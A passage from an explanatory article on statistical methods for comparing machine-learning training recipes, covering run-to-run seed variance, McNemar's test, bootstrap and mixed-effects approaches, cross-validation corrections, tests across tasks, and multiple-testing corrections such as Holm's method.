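They also calculated how often a comparison of single runs would make a true improvement look like a loss. With a spread of about 30 points, this would happen in 33% to 44% of comparisons if the true improvement were 7.7 points, the size of a published gain for another agent. It would happen in 25% to 34% if the true improvement were 20 points. These figures assume that the other agent's results vary as much as their own results, which they could not check.

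## Can many test examples make up for few training runs?

Most teams can't afford dozens of training runs, but test examples cost little. A common shortcut is to train each recipe once and test the difference over thousands of examples. With this shortcut, the team with ten picture categories would need only its first two models, which correctly label 94.4% and 94.7% of the same 10,000 pictures.

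### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers, the usual choice is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts by counting which pictures each model gets right:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 9,205 | 235 |
| Model A wrong | 265 | 295 |

On 9,500 pictures, the models are both right or both wrong, so these pictures favor neither. If the models were equally accurate, the other 500 would split about evenly. With b for the number of pictures that only B gets right and c for the number that only A gets right, the formula is

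χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here it gives (265 − 235)² / 500 = 1.8. The threshold at the 5% level is 3.84, so the difference is not significant (p = 0.18).

A paired t-test over examples makes the same comparison for graded scores, such as the loss. For the 10,000 pictures, each difference between the two models' scores is 1, 0 or −1, and t is 1.34, the square root of 1.8.

With 100,000 pictures and the same proportions, χ² would be 18 and the p-value about 0.00002. That would be strong evidence that model B is more accurate than model A on pictures of this kind, which is what the team needs to know to choose between these two finished models.

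A significant difference between the two models would not show that recipe B is better than recipe A. With only one model from each recipe, the data can't show how much the accuracy would change if the team trained again. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish the *learning approach*, which is the recipe, from the *model*, which is one set of weights it produces. They object to reading a result about two models as a result about two approaches, not to the significance tests themselves.

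### One recipe compared with itself

Reimers and Gurevych measured how often this mistake would occur. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding names or events in text, they trained the same network 100,000 times, changing only the random seed. They randomly divided the models into two groups, paired them off and tested each pair with a bootstrap over the test set at the 5% level. Both models in a pair came from the same recipe, so every significant result would have misled someone comparing recipes.

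Depending on the task, between 10.7% and 34.5% of the pairs differed significantly. The rate was highest for detecting events in the ACE 2005 dataset. A gap of about 2 points in F1 was enough for significance there, but one pair in 20 differed by more than 4.3 points, and the largest gap was 9.0.

Researchers often train many models and submit only the one that scores best on a *development set*, a separate set of examples for making such choices. This should at least remove the failed runs. Reimers and Gurevych repeated the experiment with the best of 50 runs on each side and still found significant differences in 9.4% to 29.1% of pairs. Development scores predicted test scores poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.42 at best and about zero for one task.

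Treating each run's test score as a single observation eliminated the excess false positives. With 25 runs in each group, Welch's test was significant in 4.6% to 5.2% of comparisons, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave almost the same rates.

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, found the same problem in systems that detect cancer in medical scans. They retrained published systems for prostate and pancreatic cancer seven times each and one for lung cancer ten times. Each system combined the outputs of at least five networks, which should have reduced the variation between runs. They measured AUROC, the probability that the system gives a random patient with cancer a higher score than a random patient without it. The best and worst runs differed by 2.3 percentage points for prostate cancer, 3.8 for pancreatic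 cancer and 1.7 for lung cancer.

Bosma and colleagues then compared the runs of each system with one another, using a bootstrap over the patients in the test set. Of 174 one-sided comparisons, 26 (15%) had a p-value below 0.05 and 12 (6.9%) had one below 0.01. Each pair of runs was compared in both directions, so there were only 87 different pairs. In 26 of them (30%), one run was significantly better than the other, compared with an expected 10%. The 174 comparisons also come from just 24 trained systems, so the confidence interval they give for the 15% (9.6% to 20.2%) is too narrow.

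As an alternative, they recommend a permutation test on the runs' scores. In 30,000 simulated comparisons with ten runs on each side, it gave p-values below 0.05 in 4.7% of cases and below 0.01 in 1.0%. The comparisons were simulated because real training runs would have taken too much compute.

Bosma and colleagues also estimated how retraining would change the ranking in PI-CAI, a public contest in detecting prostate cancer. If every entry's score varied as much as their own prostate system's did, the leading entry would have a 38% chance of coming first again. They add that this matters less to a hospital, which will use one trained system and needs to know how good that one is.

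### The run part and the example part

A recipe's average score is subject to both run-to-run variation and sampling error from the choice of test examples. For n runs tested on the same m examples, the variance is roughly

Var(mean score) ≈ σ_run² / n + σ_ex² / m

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the accuracies that the recipe's models would have on an unlimited supply of test examples, and σ_ex is the standard deviation of the scores on single examples. A larger test set reduces only the second term.

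Suppose that a recipe's models are right 90% of the time on average and that σ_run is 0.5 points. A right answer counts as 100 points and a wrong one as 0, so σ_ex is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 points. For one run and 10,000 examples, the variance is 0.25 + 900 / 10,000 = 0.34, so the standard error is 0.58 points. With ten times as many examples, the standard error falls only to 0.51. Training four more models instead would reduce it to 0.37.

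| Test examples | Standard error, one run | Standard error, five runs | False positives, McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 78% |

The last column shows how often McNemar's test at the 5% level would find a significant difference between two single runs of this recipe, if on 10% of the examples exactly one of the two models is right. The rate rises with the size of the test set because McNemar's test accounts only for error from the choice of examples. As that error shrinks, the test detects smaller differences between the two models. Those differences are real, but they come from the random seed. With enough examples, almost any two training runs will differ significantly.

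The shortcut does work if σ_run is close to zero. This may be true of image classifiers like Jordan's, whose errors are nearly independent and would average out over a large enough test set. If the errors are fully independent, the variance of b − c between two runs of the same recipe equals the expected value of b + c, as McNemar's formula assumes.

The team's example fits this pattern. Its run-to-run spread of 0.16 points is 16 pictures, so the difference between two runs should have a variance of 2 × 16², or 512, which is close to the 500 pictures that only one model got right. McNemar's test would then have about the right false-positive rate for comparing recipes too. But the team could check this only because it had trained five models with each recipe and so could measure the spread.

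### Retraining and redrawing in image generators

Image generators have no test questions, so researchers have the model generate a large set of images and calculate an FID, which compares the set as a whole with real photographs. Each image starts from random noise, so the same model gets a slightly different FID with each new set. Many papers report an error bar from repeating the generation and scoring with a single trained model.

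Dufour and colleagues measured how much of the variation such an error bar leaves out. They trained 25 models with the same recipe but different seeds, then calculated each model's FID ten times, using new images each time. The standard deviation was 0.438 across the 25 models' average scores and 0.137 across repeated scores of the same model. Retraining therefore changed the score 3.2 times as much as redrawing the images did, or about ten times as much in terms of variance.

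A single FID from one model had a total standard deviation of about 0.46. Averaging the FIDs of ten sets of images from that model would reduce this only to about 0.44.

The ratio depends on how researchers use the models. Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how closely an image follows its category label. When Dufour and colleagues tuned this setting separately for each combination of training seed and image set, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.9.

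A lucky seed could also be mistaken for a faster training recipe. For the largest model, the best of about 20 seeds needed 1 million training steps to reach the score that the worst seed reached after 2 million. Someone who compared only these two runs could conclude that one recipe trains twice as fast as the other, and generating more images would make that false conclusion look more certain.

### Resampling runs and examples together

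A bootstrap can account for both parts if it resamples both. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed such a method, the *Multi-Bootstrap*, along with 25 retrained copies of Google's language model BERT. Each copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips, so few other groups could have produced a collection like this for themselves. The method works as follows:

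1. For each recipe, arrange the results in a grid with a row for every test example and a column for every run.
2. Draw rows at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original grid. Do the same with the columns.
3. Calculate each recipe's average score from the selected rows and columns, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The one-sided p-value is the share of repetitions in which the new recipe does not come out ahead.

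The program always draws the same rows for both recipes, because they share a test set. It also draws the same columns for both if the runs are paired, for instance because each run of the new recipe continues from a run of the old one. Otherwise, it draws the columns separately for each recipe.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias. Both train BERT on text in which a program has randomly swapped words like "he" and "she". One adds a short phase of this training to a finished model, and the other uses the altered text from the start. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the real proportions of men and women in that occupation. Across 25 runs of each approach and 60 occupations, the correlation averaged 0.256 for the short phase and 0.192 for training from the start.

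The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when resampling only the runs, 0.053 when resampling only the occupations and 0.132 when resampling both. The small number of test examples limited this comparison more than the number of runs did, and many runs can't make up for few test examples either. An analysis of the 25 runs alone would have shown that full retraining reduces bias for these 60 occupations, but not that it does so for occupations in general.

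The Multi-Bootstrap can't make up for having only one run of each model. Every repetition then uses the same run, so the method becomes an ordinary bootstrap over examples. With five runs, it underestimates the variance due to differences between runs by a fifth on average. Sellam and colleagues' proof for the method applies to large numbers of both runs and examples, and simulations by Colas and colleagues showed that even the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable with few runs.

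### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* describes every single result as a sum of separate influences. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, write the score of one trained model on one test sentence as

score = baseline mean + recipe effect + sentence effect + residual

The recipe effect is zero for the baseline and a fixed number for the new recipe. The sentence effect is a *random effect*, which means the analysis treats the test sentences as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. To test the recipes, a program fits the model twice, with and without the recipe effect, and checks whether including it makes the observed scores much more probable.

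This formula has no term for the training run. If one run is slightly better than another on all sentences, the analysis counts thousands of small advantages as independent evidence, although they all come from one lucky seed. More runs do not fix this. In the example with σ_run = 0.5 points and 10,000 test examples, this kind of analysis would have a false-positive rate of about 42% with five runs of each recipe, the same as McNemar's test with one.

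The remedy is to add a random effect for each run. *DECoVaC* (2019) had already described a mixed model that includes the seed and repeated runs among its effects. If a team cares only about a fixed test set and has the same number of runs for each recipe, it can get practically the same answer more simply by averaging each run's scores over the test set and applying Welch's test to the averages. The mixed model is useful when the team also wants to generalize to new examples or find out where the variation comes from.

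Hagmann and colleagues did the latter for a method of training a program to summarize news articles. They measured Rouge-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. The best model trained with the new method beat the best baseline model, 44.72 to 44.15. When they included all 30 combinations of settings and seeds they had tried for the new method, its average fell to 41.06 and the baseline scored higher. Both differences had p-values below 0.0001.

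Hagmann and colleagues then divided the variance of the new method's Rouge-1 scores into its sources. Differences between articles accounted for 55.8% and one training setting for 15.0%. The random seed accounted for 0.7%, which they call negligible.

These percentages describe the score of a single summary, but a comparison of recipes uses the average over the whole test set. With 10,000 summaries, differences between articles would contribute a standard error of only about 0.1 points. The seed's contribution doesn't shrink with the number of summaries. Its variance of 0.00012, on a scale from 0 to 1, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, twice the lead of the best new model over the best baseline. This estimate is rough because it comes from five seeds, but it shows that a factor with a small share of the variance can determine which model scores higher.

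### Seeds, maps and repeated attempts

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) included a term for every source of variation in a reinforcement-learning experiment. Agents had 32 steps to find a red ball on a small grid map, seeing only the nearby squares. One kind of agent could remember earlier steps and the other could not. Reveron-Fonseca trained both kinds with the same 30 seeds and tested them on 64 new maps. The agents choose their moves partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on a map once and fail the next time. To measure this variation, Reveron-Fonseca ran every trained agent on every map three more times.

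For n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r attempts per map, the variance of an average success rate is

σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_seed×map / (n_s n_m) + σ²_noise / (n_s n_m n_r) + σ²_map / n_m

The second term, which the two-part formula lacks, covers variation from maps that happen to suit one trained agent but not another. It shrinks with more seeds and with more maps. Jordan's image classifiers are an extreme case, where this kind of variation makes up nearly all of the run-to-run spread. The last term reflects how much the maps differ in difficulty. It applies only to claims about new maps, since two recipes tested on the same maps face the same difficulty.

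For the agents without memory, the four variances were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0184 for seed and map together, 0.1313 for the noise between attempts and 0.0911 for the map. With one seed, 64 maps and one attempt on each, the standard error on these maps is √(0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64), or 7.4 percentage points. Ten times as many maps would reduce it to 5.9 points, while ten times as many seeds would reduce it to 2.4. Both use 640 test attempts, but the second takes ten training runs instead of one.

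The agents with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and the others 58.9%. According to Reveron-Fonseca, detecting a true gap of 10 points with 80% power would take 11 pairs of runs, and detecting a gap of 5 points would take 43. Making three attempts per map instead of one would lower these numbers only to 9 and 36.

Extra attempts help much more with another measure, a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent has learned the task. An agent passes if its success rate is above a threshold at two checks in a row. Noise between attempts caused 76% of the variation in this verdict, and repeating the checks with the same saved agents changed the verdict for eight of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that pass would take 93 pairs of runs with one attempt per map, but only 46 with three.

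When a claim is about new maps, the number of maps can limit how precise the estimate is. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that, even with unlimited seeds, estimating the success rate of the agents without memory to within 5 points would take about 140 maps, so 64 are too few.

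## Is it enough to change only the random seed?

The team's five runs of each recipe differ only in their seeds. All ten models learned from the same training pictures, with settings that the team chose only once. Another sample of pictures, or another search for good settings, might have given recipe B a larger lead or none at all. Whether the team needs to vary the pictures and settings too depends on what it wants to claim.

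### Models, recipes and tasks

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine types. Williams condenses them into three, and each requires something different to vary:

| Question | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| Which of two trained models is better? | Test examples |
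| Which recipe produces better models on one task? | Training runs, and training sets if the claim extends to new data |
| Which recipe is better across tasks? | Tasks |

Dietterich uses two products to illustrate the difference between the first two. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one model and builds it into every instrument, so it needs the best model. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter ships the training procedure, which learns from the messages each user flags, so it needs the procedure that does best on future training sets.

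Dietterich calls a training procedure, considered apart from its training data, a *learning algorithm*. A fair comparison of two learning algorithms has to account for chance in the choice of training examples as well as randomness during training. Changing the seed varies only the randomness during training, so if every run uses the same training set, we can't tell from the scores how the result would change with a different one.

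### How much variation comes from other sources

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of randomness in training separately on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained 200 models and varied only that source.

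To vary the data, they drew a new training set with replacement from all the available examples and tested the model on examples left over. They also repeated the *hyperparameter search*, the automatic search for good settings such as the learning rate. They ran each of three methods 20 times, with up to 200 trial settings per search.

Data sampling caused the most variation. The initial weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance, and the order of the training examples for about as much as the initial weights. Hyperparameter search also matched the initial weights on average, so a team that tunes its recipe once and then changes only the initial weights misses a source of luck as large as the one it measures. (The contributions don't add up to a total, because the sources affect one another.)

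The result for data sampling combines the effects of new training sets and new test examples. On the task with pairs of texts, the models were right about 66% of the time on 277 test examples, so the choice of test examples alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this kind of calculation matched the observed variation reasonably well. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a new training set matters more than a new seed.

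The figures for initial weights may also be too low on the two language tasks, because those models all started from the same pre-trained copy of BERT and only the final layer had random initial weights.

### Why varying more sources improves the average

Varying more sources of variation makes individual scores less consistent, but it makes their average a better estimate of how well the training procedure works in general. Suppose a procedure's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points from the seed and 0.3 points from choices that a team usually holds fixed, such as the training sample and the tuned settings. A single score then has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36 points.

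If the team trains ten models and changes only the seed, averaging removes most of the variation due to the seed but none of the variation due to the fixed choices, which all ten models share. The standard error is √(0.3² + 0.2²/10), or 0.31 points, and 100 seeds would reduce it only to 0.30. If the team made every choice afresh for each of the ten runs, the standard error would be 0.11.

The seed-only scores would still look more precise. Their standard deviation is only 0.2 points, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.06, about a fifth of the true value.

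Bouthillier and colleagues express this with the correlation ρ between runs that share the fixed choices. If σ² is the variance of a single score over all sources, the average of k runs has a variance of

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρσ²

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρσ². In the example, ρ is 0.09 / 0.13, or about 0.69. Varying another source of randomness lowers ρ, and this takes no extra compute for a source such as the data order.

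In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, an average over 100 runs that differed only in initial weights was at best about as precise as an average over two runs with everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. When only the data varied, 100 runs were as precise as between two and ten fully varied runs. When everything except the hyperparameter search varied, they were as precise as between two and 100, depending on the task. Repeating the search for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for searching once, so the researchers recommend varying everything else when repeated searches would take too much computation.

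These results are about the mean score of one recipe. In a comparison, some of the luck cancels out because an easy training sample helps both recipes. Luck that favors one recipe remains, for example if the sample happens to suit B better than A. Bouthillier and colleagues advise using the same data split and, where possible, the same other random choices for both recipes in each pair of runs, then making new choices for the next pair.

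### Bethard's objection to seed-only comparisons

Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that comparisons based only on different seeds are risky whatever the goal. If researchers want to know which architecture can produce the best model, most seeds will give them models that are not the best. If they want to compare architectures in general, they should consider all the models each architecture can produce, with every learning rate and other setting. Models that differ only in their seed are "a small biased slice" of that family.

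Bethard examined 85 papers on language processing and found that 24 compared performance in this way and another 24 used a single fixed seed. The papers came from a search for "random seed" and "neural network", so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

For finding the best model, Bethard suggests tuning the seed like any other setting, then comparing the two tuned models with a bootstrap over test examples. For comparing architectures, Bethard suggests training many models with randomly chosen settings as well as random seeds.

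The first remedy compares two trained models. It suits a company that will use the better one, but not a paper that recommends a training method, because Reimers and Gurevych found that even the best of many runs depends partly on luck.

The second remedy answers the broader question, but the result depends on the range of settings the researchers sample from. A wide range includes settings that nobody would use. Including more settings can even reverse the result, as it did for the summarization method that Hagmann and colleagues studied. Repeating the hyperparameter search, as Bouthillier and colleagues did, is a compromise because it varies the settings only among those a search would select.

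### What seed-only runs do answer

Bethard's objection applies to claims about architectures. A claim about a recipe is narrower, because a recipe includes its data and settings. If the team claims only that recipe B gives higher average accuracy than recipe A with these training pictures and settings, runs with new seeds are a fair sample of the models the claim covers. Welch's test on their scores needs no correction, as Reimers and Gurevych showed in experiments that varied only the seed.

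Bethard accepts in a footnote that changing only the seed is fine when nothing else can vary. The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to this case because the training text is fixed and each entry is a complete recipe, so an entrant has no reason to try other text or another learning rate.

Changing only the seed is not enough when a team wants to generalize from the recipe to the idea behind it. Suppose recipe B adds a new kind of augmentation. Five seeds can show that B is better than A as the team ran them, but the augmentation might help only with this training set, or B might be better only because the team tuned it more carefully. Even for their broader procedure, Bouthillier and colleagues limit the conclusion to "the conditions defined by the experiments".

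### Why cross-validation scores are not independent

To claim that a result would hold on new training data, a team would ideally collect several separate training sets, train both recipes on each and apply a paired t-test to the differences. With enough data, the team can split one large collection into separate training sets and a common test set. With little data, the pieces would be too small, so researchers usually reuse the same examples across training sets.

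The standard way to do this is *cross-validation*. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data into ten equal parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. This gives ten scores, but any two training sets share eight of the ten parts.

Dietterich explains the consequence with a dataset that contains a small cluster of unusual examples. A program trains on one half of the data and tests on the other, then swaps the halves. If the whole cluster lands in one half, both scores suffer, because one model is tested on all the unusual examples without having trained on any, and the other may mistake ordinary test examples for members of the cluster. If the cluster is evenly divided, both scores improve, so the two scores rise and fall together.

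An ordinary t-test treats such scores as independent, so it counts partly repeated evidence as new. The problem is worse when researchers split the data at random many times, because the test sets then overlap too. Dietterich found that a t-test on such splits, then the most popular test in machine learning, had so many false positives that nobody should use it. The false-positive rate was only somewhat too high with ten-fold cross-validation.

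### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich proposed a test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation. The program randomly divides the data into halves, trains both recipes on the first half and tests them on the second, then swaps the halves. Each repetition gives two differences between the recipes, d₁ and d₂, and a variance s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2. Here is an example in percentage points:

| Repetition | d₁ | d₂ | s² |
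|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.020 |

The test divides the very first difference by the square root of the average variance:

t = 0.6 / √0.049 = 2.71

With five degrees of freedom, the threshold at the 5% level is 2.57, so the difference is significant.

Because each repetition splits the data in half, its two training sets have no examples in common. Dietterich put a single difference in the numerator because the average of correlated differences was sometimes far from the true value, which made t too large. In early trials, five repetitions led to fewer false positives than either fewer or more repetitions did. The test still assumes some independence that doesn't hold exactly, but its false-positive rate was acceptable in experiments.

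One drawback is that each model is trained on only half the data, and the recipe that does better on half the data may not do better on all of it. Another is that the choice of numerator is arbitrary. If the fifth repetition had come first, the same ten differences would have given a t of 0.2 / √0.049, or 0.90.

Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning*, noticed that the result could depend on factors that should not matter, and proposed a version that uses all ten differences. This version divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the variances, which here gives 1.69 / 0.49, or 3.4. That is below the threshold of 4.74, so the difference is no longer significant. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had fewer false positives and more power than the original.

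Both versions require ten training runs per recipe. For recipes that researchers can run only once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test but warns that it is suitable only if the choice of training set and the randomness of training have little effect on the results. Neural networks often don't meet this condition.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio kept the popular t-test on random splits and corrected its standard error instead. They presented the method at a conference in 1999 and published it in full in 2003. For J splits whose differences have a standard deviation of s, the ordinary test uses s²/J as the variance of the average difference. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replace this with

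(1/J + n₂/n₁) s²

where n₁ is the number of training examples in each split and n₂ the number of test examples.

The added term accounts for the correlation ρ between scores from different splits. The correct factor is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), but ρ is hard to estimate from one dataset, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the fraction of the data used for testing. This would be the right value if a score depended on the test examples and the size of the training set, but not on which examples were in the training set.

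For ten splits with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the factor rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 10/90, or 0.211. The standard error is therefore √2.11, or about 1.45 times as large. Suppose recipe B leads by an average of 0.30 points over the ten splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40:

| | Standard error | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.126 | 2.37 | 0.04 |
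| Corrected | 0.184 | 1.63 | 0.14 |

The gap between the uncorrected and corrected standard errors widens as researchers add splits. With 100 splits, the uncorrected standard error would fall to 0.04, but the corrected one would fall only to 0.14, because splitting the same examples again adds little information about new examples.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the methods on 500 datasets of 300 letter images each. They compared a decision tree with another simple classifier, which they had weakened until the two were about equally accurate. The uncorrected test had a false positive rate far above the nominal 10%. The corrected test's rate was usually close to 10% or slightly below it, and the test had more power than Dietterich's 5×2 test. It also requires no extra training. The correction is only approximate, and it will be too small if the overlap between training sets makes the scores more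 similar than the formula assumes.

Bouthillier and colleagues also resampled a single dataset, but they did not use this correction. That is consistent with their goal, because they define a recipe's performance as its average over random splits of the dataset they have. The correction is for claims about new data from the same source.

### Claims across tasks

Running more seeds or data splits on CIFAR-10 cannot show that a recipe will also do better on medical scans. For a claim about tasks in general, each task counts as one observation, and extra runs only make that observation more precise. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out that treating each task as one observation removes the problem of overlapping training sets. Each task's score can still come from cross-validation, because the test depends on how results vary between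 tasks, not between splits.

Counting only the tasks on which the difference is significant would be a mistake. Demšar imagines a recipe that beats another on all of 1,000 tasks, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of these wins, but not all 1,000 together.

Averaging scores over tasks can mislead, because a one-point gain may be trivial on one task and impressive on another, and a very large gain on a single task can hide losses elsewhere. Demšar therefore recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two recipes, with one score difference per task. For more than two, he recommends the *Friedman test*, which uses only each recipe's rank on each task.

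Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version uses fixed settings, two tune one setting each and the last tunes both. The test works as follows:

1. On each dataset, rank the versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Tied versions share the average of their ranks.
2. Average each version's ranks over the datasets. The untuned version averaged 3.143, the two with one tuned setting 2.000 and 2.893, and the one with both 1.964.
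3. Measure how far these averages are from 2.5, the expected value if all four versions are equally good. For k versions and N datasets with average ranks Rⱼ, the formula is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

Here χ² is 9.28. The χ² version of the test is too cautious, so Demšar converts this to F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²), which is 3.69. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 2.85, so at least one version differs from the others.

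Researchers need a second test to find out which one. To compare all four versions with one another at the 5% level, Demšar requires a gap of 1.25 in average rank. The best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so no pair differs significantly. If the researchers had planned to compare only the untuned version with the other three, a gap of 1.16 would have been enough, and tuning both settings would have been a significant improvement. Researchers who only want to know whether new recipes beat a baseline should therefore compare each recipe only with the baseline.

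Many papers don't have enough tasks for these tests. According to Bouthillier and colleagues, machine-learning papers typically use only three to five datasets. With five, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can't reach significance at the 5% level, even if the new recipe does better on every one. They mention an alternative, proposed by Rotem Dror and others in 2017, that tests each dataset separately, corrects for the number of tests and accepts a recipe only if it improves on every dataset. This works better with few datasets, but it supports a claim about those datasets only.

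The tests also treat the tasks as a random sample of those the claim covers. Demšar's 14 datasets came from a public repository, and all involved sorting examples into two classes. They provide reasonable evidence about similar problems, but little evidence about how the same settings would affect a task with hundreds of classes.

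## What happens when many changes are tested and the best is kept?

Most teams try many changes before they find one worth reporting. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to recipe A, none of which has any effect, and tests each against its own baseline runs at the two-sided 5% level. Each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. At the 1% level, it is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If the team reported only the winning change, it would look to readers like any other significant result.

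Separate baseline runs for every change would use a lot of compute, so teams usually compare all their changes with the same baseline runs. The 20 tests then share an error, because a baseline that happens to score low makes every change look better than it is. If the baseline has as many runs as each change, the chance of at least one false gain falls to about 21% at the 5% level and 6% at the 1% level. The average number of false gains stays the same, so they tend to come in groups. Several significant gains at once may seem to confirm one another when they all result from the same low-scoring baseline.

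Extra baseline runs reduce this risk. With 20 changes and a fixed total number of runs, the comparisons are most precise when the baseline has about 4.5 (√20) times as many runs as each change.

### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, a result is significant at the 5% level only if its original p-value is below 0.05 / 3. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, the sum of the three separate chances.

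*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee but finds more significant results. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and it stops at the first result that isn't significant. Suppose recipe B, with its p-value of 0.017, was one of three new recipes:

| Recipe | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
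| B | 0.017 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.040 |

At the 5% level, only C is significant with the Bonferroni correction, but all three are significant with Holm's method. If C's p-value had been 0.020, B's would have been the smallest, and multiplying it by three would have given 0.051. Holm's method would then have stopped with no significant results. A corrected p-value also can't be lower than the one before it, which is why all three corrected p-values for RealGuard were 0.0123.

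To see why the smaller multipliers are safe, suppose that two of the three recipes are useless. When Holm's method first accepts a useless recipe, both are still on the list, so the cutoff is at most 0.05 / 2. The chance that either of them has a p-value that low is at most 5%. Neither this argument nor Bonferroni's requires independent tests, so both corrections work when the recipes share a baseline.

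Correcting for multiple tests makes real gains harder to detect. With 20 changes, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. If a single test at the 5% level would detect a real gain 80% of the time, the corrected test would detect it only about 41% of the time. Getting back to 80% would take about 90% more runs.

### A study with 290 tests

Mao and colleagues used Holm's method in their study of random rewards, where a coin toss decided whether to reward each of a language model's answers. They divided 290 tests into seven families of 10 to 150 tests and corrected within each family. They treated each training seed, rather than each of the 200 test questions, as an independent observation.

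One family of 15 tests compared two kinds of training text. In both, random tokens replaced the math problems, but one kind kept the instruction to solve a math problem and the other did not. The main model started with an accuracy of 20.5% on real problems, and they trained it with 32 seeds on each kind:

| Outcome | With instruction | Without | p | Corrected for 15 tests | Corrected for 290 tests |
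|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, up or down | 12.6 points | 1.1 points | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Runs that changed by over 10 points | 16 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Runs that ended at 5% or lower | 8 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Average gain | −3.0 points | −0.1 points | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The first two results remain significant even when all 290 tests count as one family. They show that the instruction made accuracy change more, but not that it improved accuracy on average.

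Another family of 12 tests compared earlier and later versions of the model. Across eight seeds, the later versions scored 17.3 points higher after training with random rewards. The p-value was 0.0078 before correction and 0.094 after it. With eight pairs, the sign-flipping test can't give a p-value below 0.0078, and no comparison in this family had more than eight, so none could have been significant after correction. The corrected p-value therefore doesn't suggest that the difference was luck. With nine pairs, a difference in the same direction for every seed would have given a corrected p-value of 0.047.

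The result of a correction also depends on how the tests are grouped into families, and a researcher who groups them after seeing the p-values can choose small families. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these analyses after seeing their results. The correction covers the tests they list but not their earlier choices, including the training settings, which they selected using 1,224 exploratory runs.

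### Picking favorable seeds

Reporting only the best runs is a form of repeated testing that a list of tests would not show. Suppose recipe B is identical to recipe A, and the team trains A with five seeds and B with ten, then reports only B's best five. In a Mann–Whitney test with five scores on each side and no ties, B has to win at least 23 of the 25 comparisons to be significantly better at the 5% level. This happens in 1.6% of experiments if the team trains B with five seeds and reports them all, but in 18.6% if it reports the best five of ten.

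A similar problem can occur without any training. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, examine public contests in which each accepted entry becomes the next baseline. In one, ECDSA.Fail, the submission determines the test inputs, and entrants can alter the inputs without altering the circuit by changing a number in the file. In 19 of 400 accepted entries, the entrants had only searched for a number that gave favorable inputs. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs after submission, so that entrants can't try them beforehand.

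Entrants can also resubmit a useless change until it passes by chance. If the organizers train the entry and the current best once each and accept any lead, a useless change passes 50% of the time, and has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Zanolini and Le propose basing the prize on fresh runs and charging a fee for every submission, at least as large as the prize a useless change would win on average.

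### Adding runs until the result is significant

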